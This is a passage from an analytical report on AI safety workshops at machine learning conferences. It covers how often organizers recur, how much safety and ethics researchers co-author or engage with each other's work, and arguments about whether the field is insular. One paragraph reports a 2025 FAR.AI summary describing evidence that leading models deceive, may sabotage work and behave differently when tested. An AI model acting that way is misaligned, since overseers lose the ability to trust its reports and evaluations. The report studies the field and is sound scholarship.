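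By these standards, organizers returned about as often at the 2016 and 2017 workshops as is usual for a new series with a small team. Recent workshops have had fewer repeat organizers than most conferences.

### The effect of including other workshops

The sample leaves out workshops on related subjects, which several of the same people also organized. Adding workshops in stages up to 2022 shows how much this omission affects the count of returning organizers.

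| Workshops counted | Seats | People | Seats held by people with more than one | First-time organizers at NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016, NIPS 2017, ICLR 2019 and NeurIPS 2022 | 23 | 17 | 48% | 3 of 5 |
| Also ICML 2016 and 2017 | 33 | 21 | 55% | 3 of 5 |
| Also ICLR 2021 | 40 | 27 | 50% | 2 of 5 |
| Also three security and robustness workshops, 2018–2019 | 60 | 38 | 57% | 1 of 5 |

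The last row covers three workshops. Papernot, Tramer, Chaudhuri, Fredrikson and Steinhardt organized the NeurIPS 2018 security workshop. The other two, both at ICML 2019, were the security workshop with ten organizers and Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning, for which ICML lists Li, Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks, Dietterich and Gilmer. The listing gives only surnames, but this Li is almost certainly Sharon Li, who spoke at NeurIPS 2022.

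The share of seats held by repeat organizers stays fairly stable, at 48% to 57%, depending on which workshops are counted, but the figure for a single committee can change much more. First-time organizers made up 60% of the NeurIPS 2022 team on the narrowest count and 20% on the widest. The difference arises because Song is no longer a newcomer if ICLR 2021 is included, and Hendrycks is no longer one if the robustness workshop is included. The robustness workshop arguably belongs in the main count, since robustness is close to reliability, so 20% is a defensible figure for 2022.

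Repeat organizers held 33% of the seats across all 15 safety workshops. This share rises or falls depending on which neighbouring workshops are added. Including the three security and robustness workshops raises it to 38%. Including Cooperative AI, Evaluating Evaluations and the 2022 workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning instead lowers it to 28%, because only one of their 25 organizers, Bo Li, also organized a workshop in the main sample.

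The security workshops also shared reviewers and authors with the safety workshops. The NeurIPS 2018 security workshop and the ICLR safety workshop five months later had no organizers in common, but 12 of the 34 people who reviewed for the first took part in the second. Six reviewed again, four were authors, Uesato was an organizer, and Catherine Olsson was a panelist.

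## Whether the workshops connected separate research communities

A committee made up entirely of first-time organizers may still come from the same community as the previous committee, with the same training, funders and friends. A workshop connects separate communities if its organizers, reviewers, speakers and authors come from groups that otherwise seldom work together. A workshop that one already connected group runs mainly for itself does not, even if it takes place at a general conference.

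A workshop can be a bridge between two groups and leave others apart, so the evidence has to be sorted by divide.

| Divide | Evidence of a bridge | Evidence of an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and mainstream machine learning | Authors and speakers new to safety, some of whom publish on it later | Participants who already work on safety and would have met anyway |
| Near-term and long-term safety | Methods from one applied to the other, and open debate about whether they fit | Two sets of papers that share only a title |
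| Safety and ethics | Joint papers, and papers that answer the other field's arguments | Separate sessions and no joint work afterwards |

A varied list of names is weak evidence on any of the three, because people can share a program without working together.

The third divide also depends on how safety research is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining it as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI fits poorly with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their own field. Under that definition, a study of biased hiring software would already be safety research, and there would be no divide.

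### How often safety and ethics researchers write together

The most detailed measurements concern the connection between safety and ethics research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve venues. Four of the venues cover AI and machine learning in general (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI), five cover language processing, and three specialize in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems.

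They searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept 11,831 papers. A language model then removed those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.

Each paper's score is its number of safety terms divided by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper that scores 1 is a safety paper, one that scores 0 is an ethics paper, and any other is mixed. Each author's score is calculated the same way from all their papers.

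| Label | Papers | Authors with at least two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 (44.6%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Ethics only | 2,959 (45.9%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| All | 6,442 | 4,564 |

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out the 16,126 people with only one paper in the set. They report that 83.1% of collaborations overall joined members of the same group, a measure called homophily. The figure was 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

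It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both group figures, since an average would fall between them. The three numbers agree if each group's figure is a share of every tie that touches the group. Let *S* be the number of ties within safety, *E* the number within ethics and *X* the number between them:

- Overall: (*S* + *E*) ÷ (*S* + *E* + *X*)
- Safety: *S* ÷ (*S* + *X*)
- Ethics: *E* ÷ (*E* + *X*)

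The published percentages imply that, of every 100 ties, 46.9 are within safety, 36.2 are within ethics and 16.9 are between the two. Safety's figure is then 46.9 out of 63.8, and ethics' is 36.2 out of 53.1. Each group's total includes all 16.9 cross-group ties, but the overall total counts them only once. Counting them twice in the overall total would give 83.1 out of 116.9, or 71.1%, which falls between the group figures. Roytburg and Miller do not state these formulas, but the formulas reproduce every row of the paper's homophily table to within rounding.

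If the same ties joined people at random, about 51% would stay within a group. Cross-group ties are about a third as common as chance would predict, so the groups are separated, though far from completely.

### Half the authors use both vocabularies

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. Under the scoring rule, a safety-only author and an ethics-only author cannot have written a paper together, because any safety or ethics term in that paper would make at least one of them mixed, so every cross-group tie must involve a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they placed mixed authors, but they presumably assigned each one to the side closer to that author's score. If so, 83.1% is the share of ties between authors who lean the same way.

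The links between papers fit this reading. When two papers count as linked because they share an author, 71.2% of all links connect papers from the same community (homophily). For safety papers the figure is only 46.5%, so more than half of their links lead to ethics papers.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authorship between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, are on 58.0% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a few individuals.

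That conclusion needs a comparison with arbitrary groups in the same network. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths, so the best-connected authors matter almost as much between arbitrary groups. Removing the 50 authors with the most co-authors reduced the top 1%'s share to 13.2% in the real network and 14.1% with shuffled labels, so the fragility is not specific to safety and ethics either.

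The pattern is similar for distances, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. The share is 23.6% for pairs within safety but only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Some of the apparent gap between the two fields therefore comes from sparse connections among ethics researchers.

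### Limits of the co-authorship study

Keywords are a rough way to assign people to fields. In a test on 75 unrelated papers, the safety terms matched 41% and the ethics terms 56%. The language model removed most irrelevant papers, but the labels still come from counting terms. A safety paper can therefore be labeled mixed just because it contains an ethics term, which makes the fields look closer than they are.

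The placement of some terms is also debatable. "Explainability" is on the safety list, although ethics researchers study it too. "AI governance" is on the ethics list, so many papers like those at ICML's governance workshops would count as ethics or mixed.

Joint papers cause a problem in the opposite direction. Each one counts towards the scores of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to get similar labels automatically. If two people have two papers each and share one, half of each person's record is identical. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, so the shuffled network understates how much homophily the method would produce on its own.

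Co-authorship is a strict measure of contact because it misses people who cite, review or argue with each other, which is most of what happens at a workshop. Roytburg and Miller included workshop papers only if the proceedings published them. This rule excluded the ICLR 2019 workshop, whose organizers had ruled out proceedings and which also took place before the study's first year. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML are missing too. The study therefore describes the divide between the communities but provides little evidence of whether workshops narrowed it. It also leaves out authors with one paper, including many of the newcomers a successful workshop would attract.

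### Papers that engage with the other field

Reading what papers say about the other field avoids some of these problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, took 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 from safety researchers and laboratories. They had a language model score each paper on how directly it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. The scores sort papers into four modes:

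| Mode | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little or no discussion of the other field's positions | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Both fields' concerns appear together, without engaging the other's arguments | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Engages with disagreements and builds a shared problem or method | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Rejects the other field's framing | 32 |

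The table excludes nineteen papers whose full text was unavailable. Of the remaining ethics and safety papers, 95.4% do not engage with the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to it.

These counts are approximate. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a subset by hand, their initial agreement with the model was only moderate for engagement and lower for integration. It rose after they reconsidered their own scores in light of the model's reasons. They checked only 100 of the papers classed as disengaged, so they may have missed some that do engage. Still, many more papers would have to be misclassified for engagement to be common.

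Of the 59 bridging papers, about 31% deal with moral reasoning and 25% with learning reward functions. These papers often apply a safety method to the question of whose values a system should follow. None of the bridging papers is about robustness to attacks, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. The largest group of papers at the ICLR 2019 workshop was about attacks on models, so the workshop's most common topic was among the least likely to connect safety with ethics.

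Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who did not study communities, point out that connecting them may be undesirable. Separate groups can pursue different lines of research without agreeing on a common one. A low number of joint papers is therefore evidence of a divide but not, by itself, of a failure.

### Fairness researchers at the ICLR 2019 workshop

The ICLR 2019 workshop had more contact with ethics research than its two fairness papers suggest. At least eight of its 44 reviewers had published on fairness or accountability: Solon Barocas, Nina Grgic-Hlaca, Niki Kilbertus, Joshua Kroll, Luca Oneto, Chris Russell, Kush Varshney and Muhammad Bilal Zafar. Their research subjects and the collaborations described next are drawn from general knowledge, and both need checking before anyone repeats the count.

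Grgic-Hlaca, Kilbertus and Zafar had already written papers with Adrian Weller, one of the organizers, so his existing contacts may explain part of the reviewers' variety. The connection between the fields is still real, but Weller had probably made it before the workshop.

One panel suggested collaboration between fields. According to Krakovna, the panelists on research priorities recommended developing formal definitions of fairness with more input from social scientists. There is no record of a project that followed from this recommendation.

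The later SoLaR workshops invited both communities, but their separate track for philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers may have let each group keep to its own discussion. Roytburg and Miller recommend that workshops require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and that mixed panels judge the results. This would almost certainly produce joint papers, but probably fewer submissions, since most researchers would first have to find a partner in the other field. SoLaR's panel on whether to keep pursuing more general models came closer to critical bridging, because the panelists were likely to disagree.

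### Shared methods in near-term and long-term safety

The ICLR 2019 organizers stated their aims more clearly than most. ICLR lists three outcomes they expected: the conference's researchers would take the effects of their work more seriously, concerned researchers would have a forum, and people working on near-term and long-term safety would look for overlaps in their problems and approaches. The first outcome concerns the divide between safety research and mainstream machine learning, and the third the divide within safety research.

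The panelists found overlaps mainly in methods, such as interpretability and the study of adversarial examples, but warned that solutions might not transfer.

Adversarial inputs illustrate the warning. Many defences of the time protected a classifier against tiny changes to an image. A system searching for high reward isn't limited to inputs close to ordinary ones, so a guarantee about tiny changes may not cover the loophole it finds. Both groups can therefore use the same research to describe a problem, but it may not give them the same solution. The panel on priorities recommended work on attacks with more realistic assumptions, and more complex test environments for value alignment, such as one where a system must build new structures in Minecraft without disturbing existing ones.

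The workshop's discussions connected separate research communities, because participants compared methods and identified where the comparison failed. The papers are weaker evidence of a connection, since only five of the 35 were on long-term safety, so most authors could have spent the day on near-term problems.

This divide has since narrowed, mostly for reasons unrelated to workshops. FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit that held an event before ICML in 2024, held another before NeurIPS in 2025. Its summary, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), describes evidence that leading models already deceive, may sabotage work and behave differently when tested. In 2019 those were mostly long-term concerns. Researchers who studied them as future possibilities can now test for them in systems now in use, so they have more in common with people who study current faults.

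### The enclave argument

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make the broadest case that AI safety is one community. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

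Their argument has three steps. The community recruits and trains people through forums and career advice. Its forecasts, research papers and prize competitions give those people problems to work on and reasons to consider them urgent. Members then take jobs at technology companies, universities and policy organizations, where they continue to influence debates about AI.

Organizers from a university, a company and a nonprofit may all belong to the same research community, so a count by sector can make a committee look more mixed than it is. The NeurIPS 2022 committee is a fairly good example, since three of its five members were a nonprofit's director and his two former doctoral advisers.

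Funding may also have connected the communities. At least eight of the 15 safety workshops counted from 2016 to 2026 either had an organizer who worked for or had co-founded a safety nonprofit, or received money from a funder or research center concerned with existential risk. They are the workshops at ICML and NIPS in 2016, ICLR in 2019 and 2021, and NeurIPS in 2022, along with SoLaR 2024, Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents and the first governance workshop. This test is as loose as the one Abdalla and Abdalla applied to company ties. The ICLR 2021 workshop meets it because of a $3,000 grant, although nearly all of its papers were about attacks and defences.

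*Epistemics Part 1*, a post from the blog Reflective Altruism, claims more harshly that "purchased symposia" at machine learning conferences make a movement driven by blogs look respectable. "Purchased" is the wrong word for how workshops win their places, because conference chairs select the proposals and most known grants were small. The word fits the $100,000 in prizes at NeurIPS 2022 better. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, authors could win a share of the half reserved for existential risk only if they engaged with existing arguments about that risk or with strategies to reduce it. Those prizes paid outsiders to take up the community's questions, so the contact went in only one direction.

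Two of the four subjects Ahmed and colleagues chose, research and prizes, overlap with conference workshops, but workshops were not a subject of their own. Their argument gives a reason to look for hidden ties between organizers, but it cannot show how many there are.

A later proposal for research standards, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), draws on their study to warn that a close-knit group relying on trust and reputation may come to think alike. It proposes requiring researchers to publish enough for outsiders to check their claims, even if the group stays close-knit. Workshops provide a modest version of this check because authors have to satisfy reviewers. But the organizers choose the reviewers, so the benefit depends on how far outside their own circle they recruit.

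### Replies from a small field

The main reply to criticism of overlapping workshop committees is that every new field begins with a few people who know each other, and that people with nowhere else to meet will naturally serve together. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes AI safety as a young community with no conference of its own, which relied on workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI.

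Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which is mostly critical of the field, acknowledges that safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, so their tight social network is unsurprising. Other academics also contributed to the isolation. David Krueger, who helped organize three of the safety workshops, recalls that until recently most other academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Transformer discloses that its main funder also pays for much of the research it discusses, which makes its criticism somewhat more persuasive.

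If the reply is right that the early overlap came from a shortage of people, the overlap should have shrunk as the field grew. It did at the machine learning conferences, where most organizers since 2019 have been new. The engineers' series at AAAI and IJCAI kept the same core organizers throughout, but it had little overlap with the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, so it does not support their argument.

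The falling overlap among organizers is evidence against the claim that a handful of people run all the workshops, but it does not show where the new organizers came from. They might have entered through the same training programs and forums, in which case the community has grown without becoming more open. Testing this would require data on each organizer's earlier training and funding, which the workshops do not publish.

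Evidence also suggests that the communities remain separate outside the workshops. According to Transformer, Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three reasons for not publishing at machine learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Transformer also reports that language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the usual academic venues and rediscover existing methods. Safety researchers who submit to conference workshops are doing what these critics ask, so the workshops probably reduce the isolation, even if they reach only part of the field.

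It is harder to tell whether FAR.AI's own events connected separate communities. They drew 129 people in Vienna in 2024 and more than 300 in San Diego in 2025. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports nearly 200 attendees from leading AI companies, universities, governments and safety organizations, but Ahmed and colleagues would expect even a single community to have members in all of these. Holding the events beside a major conference saves people a second trip. It also lets safety researchers meet without attending a workshop open to everyone.

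### Whether outsiders later published on safety

The best test of whether the workshops connected safety researchers with mainstream machine learning is what their speakers, authors and audiences did afterwards. No follow-up study of these people has turned up, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

Gillian Hadfield, who came from law and economics, is the clearest example of a link between communities. She spoke at NIPS in 2017, reviewed for the ICLR 2019 workshop, had a paper on regulating AI accepted there, and helped organize Cooperative AI in 2020. But she also wrote about contracts and alignment with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the organizers who invited her, so the invitation may have come from interests they already shared.

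Mykel Kochenderfer, who spoke about aircraft collision avoidance in 2016, later became co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is unrelated to the San Francisco nonprofit. He had worked on the safety of automated systems for years before the workshop, so he would probably have continued without it. One talk gives a researcher little reason to change subject, and four of the other invited speakers that year, Hill, Mansour, Tygar and Zinkevich, do not appear in the ICLR 2019 records. They could have published on safety elsewhere.

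None of the eight fairness and accountability researchers who reviewed for ICLR 2019 joined a later safety committee in the count. This shows almost nothing about whether the workshops connected the communities, because only three of all 44 reviewers (Carlini, Hashimoto and Steinhardt) joined one, and at that rate fewer than one of the eight would be expected to.

The analysts who modelled the 2022 workshop for the Center for AI Safety did not track its participants either, though they said they would want to survey people before and after future events of this kind.

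A better study would start with authors who had never published on safety before submitting to a workshop. It could compare those whose papers were narrowly accepted with those whose papers were narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group published on safety in the next three years. Without a comparison group, growth in the field would look like an effect of the workshop. Many researchers were moving into these subjects anyway. Roytburg and Miller's set of safety and ethics papers grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

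The study would have to cover several workshops. If 20% of rejected authors later published on safety and acceptance raised the share to 30%, the study would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ICLR 2019 workshop had more than 100 accepted authors, many of whom already worked on safety. Conference programs do not name rejected authors, so researchers would need the organizers' help to identify them.
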